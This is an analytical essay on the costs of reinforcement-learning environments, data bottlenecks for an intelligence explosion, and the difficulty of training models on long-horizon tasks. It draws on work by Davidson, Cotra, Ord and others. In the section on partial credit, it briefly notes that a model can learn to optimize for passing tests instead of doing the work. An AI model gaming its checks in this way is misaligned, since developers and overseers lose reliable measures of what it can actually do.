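AI companies disclose little about this spending, so most figures come from news reports and interviews. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI developer was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, a broader category that includes labelled examples.

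Mercor's sales show how fast the market grew in 2026. The company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document The Information reported on in July. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. In July Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

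These totals mix environments with other kinds of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but notes that there is no separate figure for environments. The mix seems to be shifting toward reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, another large supplier, says that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before.

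Barber and Denain's sources mostly priced a single task between $200 and $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000 for complex software engineering. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one person put a faithful copy of the messaging program Slack at about $300,000. A developer that wants to keep an environment from its rivals pays four or five times the normal price.

Mechanize thinks developers should pay more for training tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model will soon write 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and make 64 attempts at each task. One training run then costs $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer reuses the task in five runs. They argue that spending only $100 on writing the task would be a false economy. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars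 per task within about a year. The prices from early 2026 are mostly below that.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. With 16 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek's paper, the lifetime cost falls to $600. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the computation for one hard coding task costs around $10 to $1,000. One reader thought this was ten or a hundred times too low.

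At current prices, Mechanize's 10,000 years would cost roughly $11 billion. That is about 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks at $1,000 each. Month-long tasks of 160 hours would cost about the same in total, since the developer would need about 550,000 of them at $20,000 each. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so a large developer could probably afford $11 billion over several years. The recalculated total of 70,000 years would cost around $77 billion, which is much harder to justify. Both estimates assume that people know how to write and score the tasks.

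### How much of the building models can do

Costs could fall much further if models built the environments. They already do parts of the work, mostly where someone can check the result. For example, DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming competition problems but had no access to the organisers' tests, so it had an earlier model write programs that generated new tests. DeepSeek then discarded any test that rejected a solution known to be correct, and selected tests that caught solutions known to be wrong.

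Rubrics are harder to check in this way. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

Redwood Research judged in September 2025 that models would struggle to build good training environments mostly on their own. It roughly guessed that they would first need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, which it expected in perhaps three years. It also expected models to help people more and more before then, so they might take over the work gradually.

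Models have improved since that forecast. By November 2026 ChinaTalk was warning that environments lose their value as models get better, because a developer could eventually ask a model such as GPT-6 Astra to build a slide-making environment instead of buying one. But ChinaTalk gives no measurements, and suppliers' sales were still growing. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, but that doesn't show how much of the building the models do, and the salary figure probably excludes the contractors who write the tasks. The evidence is consistent with models being able to reproduce familiar environments while people still design many of the ones that challenge the newest models.

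### Too many skills and too many flaws

An economy contains a very large number of skills, and nobody knows how many would need their own environments. At $1,000 per task, a set as large as the K2 team's 5,600 office tasks would cost $5.6 million, and a thousand such sets would cost $5.6 billion. That cost doesn't look prohibitive, although 5,600 tasks may be far too few to reach expert level.

Finding and supervising the people could be more difficult. If Patel is right that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, a thousand skills would take hundreds of thousands. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but that checking their work is the main obstacle to growth. For example, a supplier has to make sure that contractors aren't secretly having a language model write the tasks. One researcher said the market is full of website copies that are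 useless because suppliers generate them carelessly with AI and leave many bugs in them. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they trust those companies to have found the good ones.

Faulty environments leave room for improvement, but Redwood Research doubts that better ones will cause the large jump in ability that some people expect. It thinks better environments already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements help sustain the existing trend. Any extra money developers spend on environments will probably come from other work that was nearly as useful. A jump would happen only if developers had so far missed most of the benefit of good environments and if environments were a much better investment than the alternatives. Redwood Research considers this possible but sees little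 public evidence for it.

This objection concerns the speed of progress and doesn't address whether people can build the missing tasks. Redwood Research expects better environments to matter a great deal over the following year or two, and even the existing trend is fast. If that trend continues until about September 2028, models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

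## The case that automated AI research will remove the shortage

A model that can do a month of professional work might also be able to do AI research, and some people expect that to end the shortage. Forethought's Tom Davidson makes this case in his September 2026 article *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. He agrees that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, perhaps millions of worked examples for every job. Like Byrnes, he thinks a better learning algorithm will solve the problem, but he expects AI systems to invent it.

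Davidson divides future AI development into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up current methods until AI systems match people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without matching growth in hardware. In the third, companies deploy AI throughout the economy and it learns thousands of specific jobs. He expects the phases to overlap somewhat. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work would probably arrive in the third phase, so a data shortage in any phase could delay it.

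### Getting to automated AI research

Davidson did not focus on the first phase, but he thinks a data shortage there is plausible. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining. A bigger problem may be that, although code is abundant, few records show research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. He also thinks reinforcement learning still generalises fairly poorly. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research, which he concludes might significantly delay the first phase.

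The concession matters more than the article's title suggests, because the rest of the argument depends on the first phase finishing. If that phase took ten years longer, AGI would also come about ten years later, however good the new algorithm was. Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with a long wait before AI systems take over AI research, and only opposes the idea of a long wait after that.

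Davidson starts the second phase at a milestone he calls AI-human parity. A company reaches it when it would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020. The researchers would keep working after that point, and Davidson guesses that people and AI together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If progress rises with the square root of labour, because experiments also need computing power, software would improve about three times as fast.

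AI systems could reach parity while still learning much less efficiently than people, if they made up for it by working faster, knowing more and running in far greater numbers. One might object that some parts of AI research have very little data, so a system that could do all of it would already have to learn from few examples. Forethought replies in a footnote that people would keep doing those parts. Without people, the AI systems would rely on constant testing and long deliberation, which would slow them down but not enough to prevent parity.

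One reader of the article still doubted that progress could accelerate in this state. Research keeps advancing, so researchers must revise their sense of what is worth pursuing after only a few new results, and a system that needs masses of examples would fall behind. If so, the argument looks nearly circular, since AI would need to learn efficiently to discover efficient learning. Reed similarly told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at inventing new paradigms.

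People could supply the missing judgement, but then the pace of research would depend partly on how quickly they could make decisions. AI systems might also manage with mediocre taste by trying far more ideas in parallel, as Davidson suggests. That would need a lot of computing power, which by definition grows slowly during a software intelligence explosion.

### Two slowdowns during the explosion

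Davidson accepts that data shortages would slow the explosion in two ways. He calls the first a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. A system that matched human researchers at using existing techniques could therefore be worse than them at using the ones it invents.

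The AI system could write up its discovery and add the paper to the next model's training data. But a model that learns inefficiently needs to see an idea in many different contexts, so somebody would have to produce tutorials and sample programs too. AI systems could write these, but Davidson notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. A company could also avoid techniques that need this extra material, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Human researchers face a similar problem, since nobody has ten years' experience with a new technique. Davidson thinks AI will eventually handle it better than people, because thousands of copies can practise at once.

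The second slowdown concerns data quality. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor examples, paying experts for good ones and building environments from software that experts wrote. These methods all rely on existing human skill. Davidson calls the best data that developers can easily obtain this way the human-quality ceiling. To go above it, an AI system must create better examples than any that exist. For instance, it could think about a problem for a long time, and developers could then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, but this uses scarce computing power.

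He does not expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An expert can already set a problem that she can't solve herself if she can recognise a correct solution, and a model that solves it has produced data above the ceiling. This reply is convincing for mathematics and code but much weaker for work with unclear rewards, where an expert may not be able to tell a brilliant business plan from a good one. AI research is probably one of the easier cases, since a researcher can test many new training methods by training a small model with each.

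Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He points out that data in many areas have been approaching the ceiling for some time. He finds it plausible that software progress has not slowed in those areas, and if so, reaching the ceiling probably has little effect. But the factor of two is his judgement, and no experiment supports it.

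### How a handicap affects acceleration

Forethought uses invented numbers to explain why these slowdowns need not end the acceleration. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes every step take 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

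The table below extends the idea to four steps. Without a shortage, each step would take half as long as the one before. All the numbers are invented, and the times are in months.

| How much longer the steps take | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 1.5 times as long at every step | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 times as long, growing by half at each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
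| 1.5 times as long, doubling at each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 1.5 times as long, tripling at each step | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 97.5 |

A constant handicap adds seven and a half months, but each step still takes half as long as the last. If the handicap grows by half at each step, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it doubles at each step, all steps take the same time, and if it triples, each step takes longer than the last.

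If each step would take *s* times as long as the previous one without a shortage, and the handicap is multiplied by *g* from one step to the next, then each step takes *s* × *g* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if *s* × *g* is below 1. The initial size of the handicap does not affect this, so Davidson can concede a large one, but he needs it to grow slowly or not at all.

How much growth would be too much depends on how strongly progress would otherwise accelerate. Models of a software intelligence explosion often summarise this with a number called *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and research effort rises in step with software efficiency, then

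*s* = 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>

where a step is one doubling of software efficiency. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. A handicap that grew by only 12% per doubling would then be enough to end the acceleration.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. One estimate, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, starts from figures for AI developers and then adjusts for limited computing power. The adjustment cuts the effective returns to research by about a factor of three, to below 1. If that is right, progress would not accelerate even with unlimited data. The paper also proposes experiments, some of which would isolate data's contribution to past software gains.

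The handicap might grow, at least for a while, because human writing about AI would gradually lose its relevance, and each new technique would leave the systems with less useful material than the one before. This loss would stop growing once they had moved entirely beyond the human literature. In his summary, Davidson describes the handicap as about the same for every later paradigm. Further on, he describes it as disappearing once AI systems can master new ideas from little material. Progress could accelerate in either case.

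The quality problem is harder to dismiss. Davidson argues that once AI is above the human ceiling, no later step can draw on human data, so the lack of it slows every step about equally. But better data could become harder to make as AI moves further beyond people, particularly if it also becomes harder to check. Davidson also raises the possibility that developers already find data a little harder to improve each year as they approach the ceiling. Past trends would then already include that slowdown, and progress above the ceiling could accelerate faster than those trends suggest.

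Progress could also speed up forever without becoming explosive in the strict sense of growing towards infinity in a finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents mathematical results suggesting that explosive growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if successive steps take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth step taking 12/n months, each step is shorter than the last but the total time grows without limit.

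Davidson is less worried about data quantity, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He was more concerned that some algorithms help much more when developers train larger models on more data, as Gundlach and colleagues found, while computing power would grow slowly during the explosion. In September he wrote that this could halve *r* and very plausibly block an explosion, though he classed it as a shortage of computing power. If *r* fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take about 59% longer than the one before.

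By November he had become more confident. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the effect is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Their computing power presumably grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain would not depend on its growth. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

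### Why a learning algorithm might transfer

Even if the explosion happens, the AI systems that come out of it will have trained mostly on AI research and closely related subjects, so they may know little about running a warehouse or a law firm. Since trained networks transfer poorly to unfamiliar work, Davidson does not expect these systems to take over most jobs immediately. He relies on the learning algorithm they will have invented to make wider automation possible later.

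A trained network's weights hold what it has learned, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that produces those weights from experience. A network that plays chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network to play Go. Similarly, an automated AI researcher might be a poor accountant, but its learning algorithm could produce a good one from a modest amount of accounting experience. Davidson cites AlphaZero, the Transformer and human learning as support, but they are not equally good evidence.

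AlphaZero is the weakest example. Chess and Go are two-player games with complete information, fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can simulate them perfectly. StarCraft II hides information and offers far more possible moves, and AlphaStar needed human games to start from. AlphaZero therefore shows that an algorithm can transfer between problems of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about transfer from a data centre to a business with sparse data and late feedback.

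The Transformer has transferred much further. Researchers developed it for text, and it now also works for images, sound and robot control. But it is a network design, which is only one part of a learning algorithm. It has also usually needed many examples in each new field, so a robotics company that adopts it still has to find robot data. The Transformer is good evidence that methods can transfer to new fields, but not that they will learn from a few examples there.

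Human learning is the closest example of what Davidson's argument requires. The brain evolved for problems such as hunting on the savanna, yet people have used it to learn writing, mathematics and string theory, often from little data. He adds that this transfer to new problems arose without anyone aiming for it, while AI companies would aim for it and measure their progress.

Even so, the example has limits. Many other animals evolved to learn in the real world, and none of them does string theory, so not every learning algorithm transfers broadly. People also designed modern jobs for human minds, so it is less surprising that human minds can do them. The brain developed through contact with the physical world and other people, then transferred to abstract subjects, whereas an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the opposite direction.

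The distinction between a network and a learning algorithm becomes less clear if AI learns on the job through in-context learning, meaning that it picks up a new task from material in its prompt without changing its weights. The trained weights are then the learning algorithm, or at least a large part of it, so a weakness in how networks generalise could affect how well the system learns outside the subjects it trained on. Forethought calls this "a bit of an in-between case". Davidson thinks learning on the job this way would need models that reason in internal representations instead of words, and perhaps design changes as large as the Transformer.

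The explosion might also be too small to produce such an algorithm. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put a 60% chance on an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one. Three years might not be enough: if the amount of data needed halved with each year of ordinary progress, closing a 100,000-fold gap with people would take about 17 such years. That rate is hypothetical, and Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. A new paradigm could close the gap much faster, but we can't predict from past trends when one will arrive.

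### Testing a learning algorithm on digital tasks

Reed's objection that researchers need real problems to compare learning algorithms on applies to this plan. Suppose researchers in an isolated data centre compare two algorithms and find that the first learns programming faster. The second might still learn hospital management faster, but they could not test that without access to a hospital. Reed wrote before the September article appeared, and Davidson does not name him in it, but the article contains an answer to his objection.

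Davidson proposes that AI companies develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and repeat until they find an algorithm that transfers well. For example, they might develop it on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a confusing government computer system. He thinks an algorithm that transfers between such different tasks will probably also transfer to real work. In his interview with Transformer, he suggested that an AI that could quickly learn law, Pokémon and how to predict drug discoveries would have mastered something general. A small sample of human tasks might then be enough to confirm it.

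This answer is fairly strong because testing an algorithm takes much less data than training a model in every occupation. AI companies can also compare algorithms on real problems from their own work, though the selection is narrow. Reed allows an exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where a company such as Anthropic can be its own customer.

The tests could still mislead researchers. If they try a thousand algorithms and keep whichever learns World of Warcraft fastest, they may find one that happens to suit that game. They would need new tasks for the final check and would have to keep replacing those tasks. AI systems could produce a huge number of tasks, but tasks from the same few systems might all omit the same features of real work.

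A program can also usually restart and score digital tasks, often within minutes, which it can't do for many real jobs. An algorithm that learns well from a thousand harmless failures may do badly when a company can tolerate only one. To test how well it learns from the market's response to a new product, researchers would have to wait 18 months for each round of results, or trust a simulation of the customers. Reed's objection therefore has little force for bookkeeping, where a company can check the work soon after the AI does it, but much more for choosing products.

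### From the data centre to the workplace

Davidson guesses that AI will learn to do most of the work in businesses that face strong competition within a year after the intelligence explosion. He expects AI by then to learn at least as efficiently as people do, and he thinks a few months of recordings could supply enough experience of most jobs. He kept to this general view in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), where he argued that neither a data shortage nor AI that excelled only in the laboratory would stop an explosion.

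Davidson is less sure that companies will hand over their data. A company's records may give it an advantage over its rivals, and AI suppliers now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. He thinks an AI company could offer a business more than it expects to earn in future profits, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. The AI company could also train a private version of its AI for that business alone, although the AI would learn more slowly than if many businesses pooled their records. Employees might resist, and owners might not trust the AI company to keep the deal. But once one company in an industry has automated its work, he expects its competitors to find it very hard to keep refusing. A government department or a monopoly would face much less competitive pressure.

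Davidson's estimate of a year is most plausible for jobs whose results appear quickly. A thousand people who each record four months of work would provide more than 300 years of experience, but none of the recordings would show a decision and its consequences 18 months later. AI could learn about such delayed consequences from older records, where they exist, or by watching people who already have good judgement. It could also launch many products at once and learn from all of them, but the first 18-month results would still arrive after the year ended.

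## What long tasks cost to learn

Waiting 18 months to see whether a product sells takes hardly any computing power, but other long tasks take a lot. A model training on a month-long software project has to write, run and repair code for the whole attempt, and may get feedback only at the end. If the cost of training rises in proportion to the delay before feedback, a skill with feedback after a day costs 86,400 times as much to learn as one with feedback after a second. Developers might then be unable to afford to teach much of the work that models still can't do, even with well-built training tasks.

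### Cotra's formula

Ajeya Cotra made this idea a central part of a well-known forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. For the hypotheses she gave the most weight, she used this formula:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>*α*</sup>

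*F* is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person processes in one second. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model improved it. The last term is the number of samples, each one horizon long. It grows with *P*, the number of weights in the model, at a rate Cotra estimated from earlier research.

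The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A customer service call may last several minutes, but the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said, so Cotra expected the horizon to be well below the length of the call.

Her worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed it takes about an hour of play to tell whether one version of the model learns faster than another. With 3 billion weights, *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion samples. (Her printed calculation uses 10<sup>11</sup> as the number of weights, but her answer matches 3 billion.) The table shows the result for three horizons, using *F* = 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP and her 2020 price of one dollar per 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

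| Effective horizon | Training computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | $65,000 |
| One hour | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $230 million |
| One day | 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $5.6 billion |

Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her middle estimate was about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP for horizons between a second and 17 minutes, 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> for horizons of up to about a week and a half, and 10<sup>38</sup> for horizons from several hours to 32 years.

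The argument that training samples must last years starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to find one, as evolution did. Evolution tested each change to the brain over an animal's lifetime. Unless there is a quicker way to tell a good learner from a slightly better one, each sample has to last months or years.

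She also gave reasons to expect something much shorter. Demonstrations and human ratings can stand in for distant results, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth long before she could notice the benefit. In some jobs, the model needs to act only at the start. A venture capitalist might study a company for a few days and then wait years for the outcome, but a model doing this job wouldn't have to run during those years.

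The average length of a practice sample depends heavily on what share of the samples have to be long. If one sample in 10,000 lasts 10,000 seconds and the others last one second, the average is two seconds. If one in 100 is that long, the average is 101 seconds. Cotra also tried a pattern in which a fixed share of the samples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on up to about 32 years. With a share of 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with 20% it is 4.4 years. She was very uncertain which pattern was closer to the truth.

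### Tests of the formula

Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman tested part of this model in 2023, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on simple video games, on the strategy game Dota 2 and on a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, they varied the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent had to look for rewards. The number of samples the agent needed was a constant set by the task plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

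The number of samples needed grows more slowly than the horizon, but mostly when the horizon is short. As an invented example, suppose a task needs 1 million samples plus 1,000 for every step. Going from one step to 100 raises the total by only about 10%. Going from one step to 100,000 raises it about a hundredfold, and beyond that the total grows nearly in proportion to the horizon. The experiment left out a second difficulty of long tasks, that rewards are often rare as well as late.

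*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an Epoch AI review, tentatively concludes that nobody can use the formula in practice to predict the cost of training transformative AI. One reason is that the horizon is hard to measure. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second and running a company gives it after months or years, which suggests a difference of up to 100 million times. But people learning to run a company get much of their feedback sooner, from customers, staff and monthly accounts, and nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter parts. The formula is also hard to apply because developers can train a model on short tasks first, after which it needs only a little practice on long ones. The reviewer still thought proportionality might hold for direct training on a single task, where it has some theoretical support.

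Cotra's forecast also looks wrong now, though apparently not because of the horizon. It centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls no longer plausible. The article attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the real figure was nearer 200%. Effective computation, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed.

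At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, covering the ten-million-fold difference between Cotra's shortest and longest horizons would take about seven years. At 3.6-fold, it would take between 12 and 13. If training requirements rise in strict proportion to the horizon, long tasks could therefore delay progress by years rather than block it permanently, but only if such rapid growth continued throughout.

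### How much a model learns from each attempt

Toby Ord raises a similar worry in an October 2025 article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how many bits of information a model can receive from pretraining and from reinforcement learning for the same amount of computation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

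In pretraining, the model learns the correct answer after each token it predicts. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the new information at about three bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a task graded only pass or fail gives the model at most one bit per episode, however long the episode is. Ord estimates that early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, and he thinks a million is a reasonable guess for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The model therefore gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token in the shorter episodes and about a millionth in the longer ones.

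The model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, an episode gives on average

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits, which comes to about 0.08 when *p* is 1%. Failure on a task that the model nearly always fails tells it very little. If an episode ten times as long still gives at most one bit, each bit costs ten times as much, so Ord's argument also leads to a cost that rises in proportion to length.

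Ord says his argument may be much weaker than it first appears. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in pretraining. Developers can also give partial scores, which carry more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. A model gains little from learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, but learning that its program works is nearly always useful. A pretrained model may already know several ways to repair a program, and a few bits could be enough to teach it which to try first. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills deeply, with some loss of breadth.

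Ord has also estimated how fast the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he finds that developers typically need 10,000 times as much RL computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Part of the evidence is an OpenAI chart. According to his post *How well does RL scale*, the chart shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from about 26% to 88% as RL computation grew 10,000-fold between the start of o1's training and the end of o3's.

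Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The AIME results are also weak evidence about task length, because they show what happens when a developer trains a model for longer on competition problems, which are much shorter than month-long projects.

### When nearly every attempt fails

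As tasks get longer, success can become so rare that the number of steps needed per success grows much faster than the task's length. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37. It completes 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Each success therefore takes about 270 steps on the shorter task and about 23 million on the longer one, an increase of about 85,000 times for a task ten times as long.

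The K2 team's method also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of such a group as

*p*<sup>*G*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>

for *G* attempts at a task that the model passes with probability *p*. With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 1%, the probability is 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain both a success and a failure to learn from. The developer would need 69 attempts per group to raise that to half. For the 1,000-step task it would need about 16,000.

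The assumption that every mistake is fatal is too pessimistic for many tasks, since a programmer or a model can find a bug an hour after introducing it. Even under that assumption, small improvements in accuracy per step make long tasks much more likely to succeed. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99% completes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. If a developer can reduce mistakes tenfold by training the model on single steps, which takes little compute, tasks ten times as long become feasible even though the model never trained on them.

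Practice on single steps may not be enough to learn long tasks. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next question. For instance, a babysitter's pay in the first problem helps set the price of a wallet in the second. A small open model solved 83% of single problems but only 20% of three-problem chains. It would have solved 57% of the chains if its mistakes had been independent. The researchers conclude that keeping track of intermediate results is a separate skill that single problems don't teach.

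### Starting with shorter tasks

Motwani and colleagues taught that skill with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets gradually harder. They trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains and from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains. Training only on single problems did not help with the longer chains, and neither did training only on five-problem chains, or on a random mixture of lengths with the same amount of computation.

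The formula for useless groups helps explain why it works to train on shorter chains first. Practice on chains of up to four problems raised the model's success on chains of five to 9.2% before it had trained on any chains that long. If every five-problem chain were equally hard, the share of 16-attempt groups the model could learn from would rise from 44% to 79%. Each stage helps the model succeed at the next length often enough to learn from it.

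Motwani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a curriculum replaces exponential growth in the number of samples with much slower, polynomial growth, though this could still be faster than linear. Their model also improved on harder mathematics tests that were not built from chains, at best about doubling its accuracy. But it still failed nine in ten chains of five school problems, and such chains are very short compared with a month of work.

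A curriculum also requires shorter versions of the task. Researchers can shorten a chain of sums by removing links, and they can shorten many software projects in a similar way. A company that wants a model to decide which products to make next could first train it on small changes to a web page, which customers react to within days. It is unclear how much this training would help the model choose products.

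### Credit for partial success

A developer can also reward progress on a long task instead of shortening it. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion weights to work in a Linux terminal, where one attempt could run to more than 300 rounds of commands. A script checked each requirement separately, and the reward was the number of checks passed divided by 20, even if the task had fewer checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earned 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy task earned 0.1.

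An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward had raised the score on a benchmark of terminal tasks from 43.8% to only 47.2%. The second run, with partial credit, raised it from 49.4% to 64.0%. The whole difference can't be attributed to partial credit, because the second run also used other training tasks, a better starting model and a method of assigning credit that had been prepared in advance. On a separate set of much longer tasks, which already awards points for partial progress, the second run raised the average score only from 23.6 to 27.9.

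Partial credit does little to close the gap that Ord describes. The median task in the T1 training set had four checks, so an attempt could earn one of five scores, which gives at most 2.3 bits of information. Pretraining provides more than that every token or two. But partial credit helps a lot when success is rare. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass-or-fail score gives 0.08 bits, while a score based on four separate checks could give up to about 29 times as much.

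Someone still has to write the tests, and the model can learn to optimize for passing them. In experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues found that the model's attempts grew longer as it tried to pass more tests. For work that no script can check, a rubric might provide partial scores.

Liu and colleagues had a model create the intermediate goals itself. In Explorer-Zero, one copy of a model explores a simulated setting, completes a task it invented and saves the simulation's state after each important part. A second copy then attempts the task and earns a reward for each saved state it reaches. Near the end of training in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% when the first copy marked no intermediate goals.

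The resulting model completed 59.7% of AppWorld's test tasks, up from 25.2% before training. A model trained on tasks written by people completed 62.7%, a small advantage given that the original AppWorld tasks took five months to produce. On a set of simulated household tasks, training on human-written tasks had a larger advantage, at 95.7% to 85.1%. Intermediate goals clearly helped, but the experiment changed both the tasks and the rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit.

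These tasks were also short by human standards. By the end of training, the first copy marked an average of 2.3 intermediate goals and took about ten turns to complete its task. The method depends on a simulation that researchers can reset and compare exactly with a saved state. They can't do either with a real company, and two well-run companies can look quite different halfway through a project.

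### Estimating the result early

A model can learn to predict its final score from what has happened so far, much as a chess player can tell mid-game that they are losing. This prediction is called a value estimate, and in T1 a second network, called a critic, makes it. Training compares the final score with the critic's prediction at each point in the attempt, and favours the model's actions when the result is better than predicted. The critic in the successful run had first been trained on another set of tasks, and its predictions accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in results. In the earlier run, a critic that started without this training was at first worse than no critic.

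The T1 critic helps with credit assignment, but it still has to wait for an attempt to finish before learning from it. Q-learning, an older family of methods, can start learning before the attempt ends. It corrects the estimate at each step by comparing it with the estimate at the next step, and it can reuse old records from any source. A company could in principle use such a method to learn from a product's first month of sales, by estimating what sales like these usually lead to.

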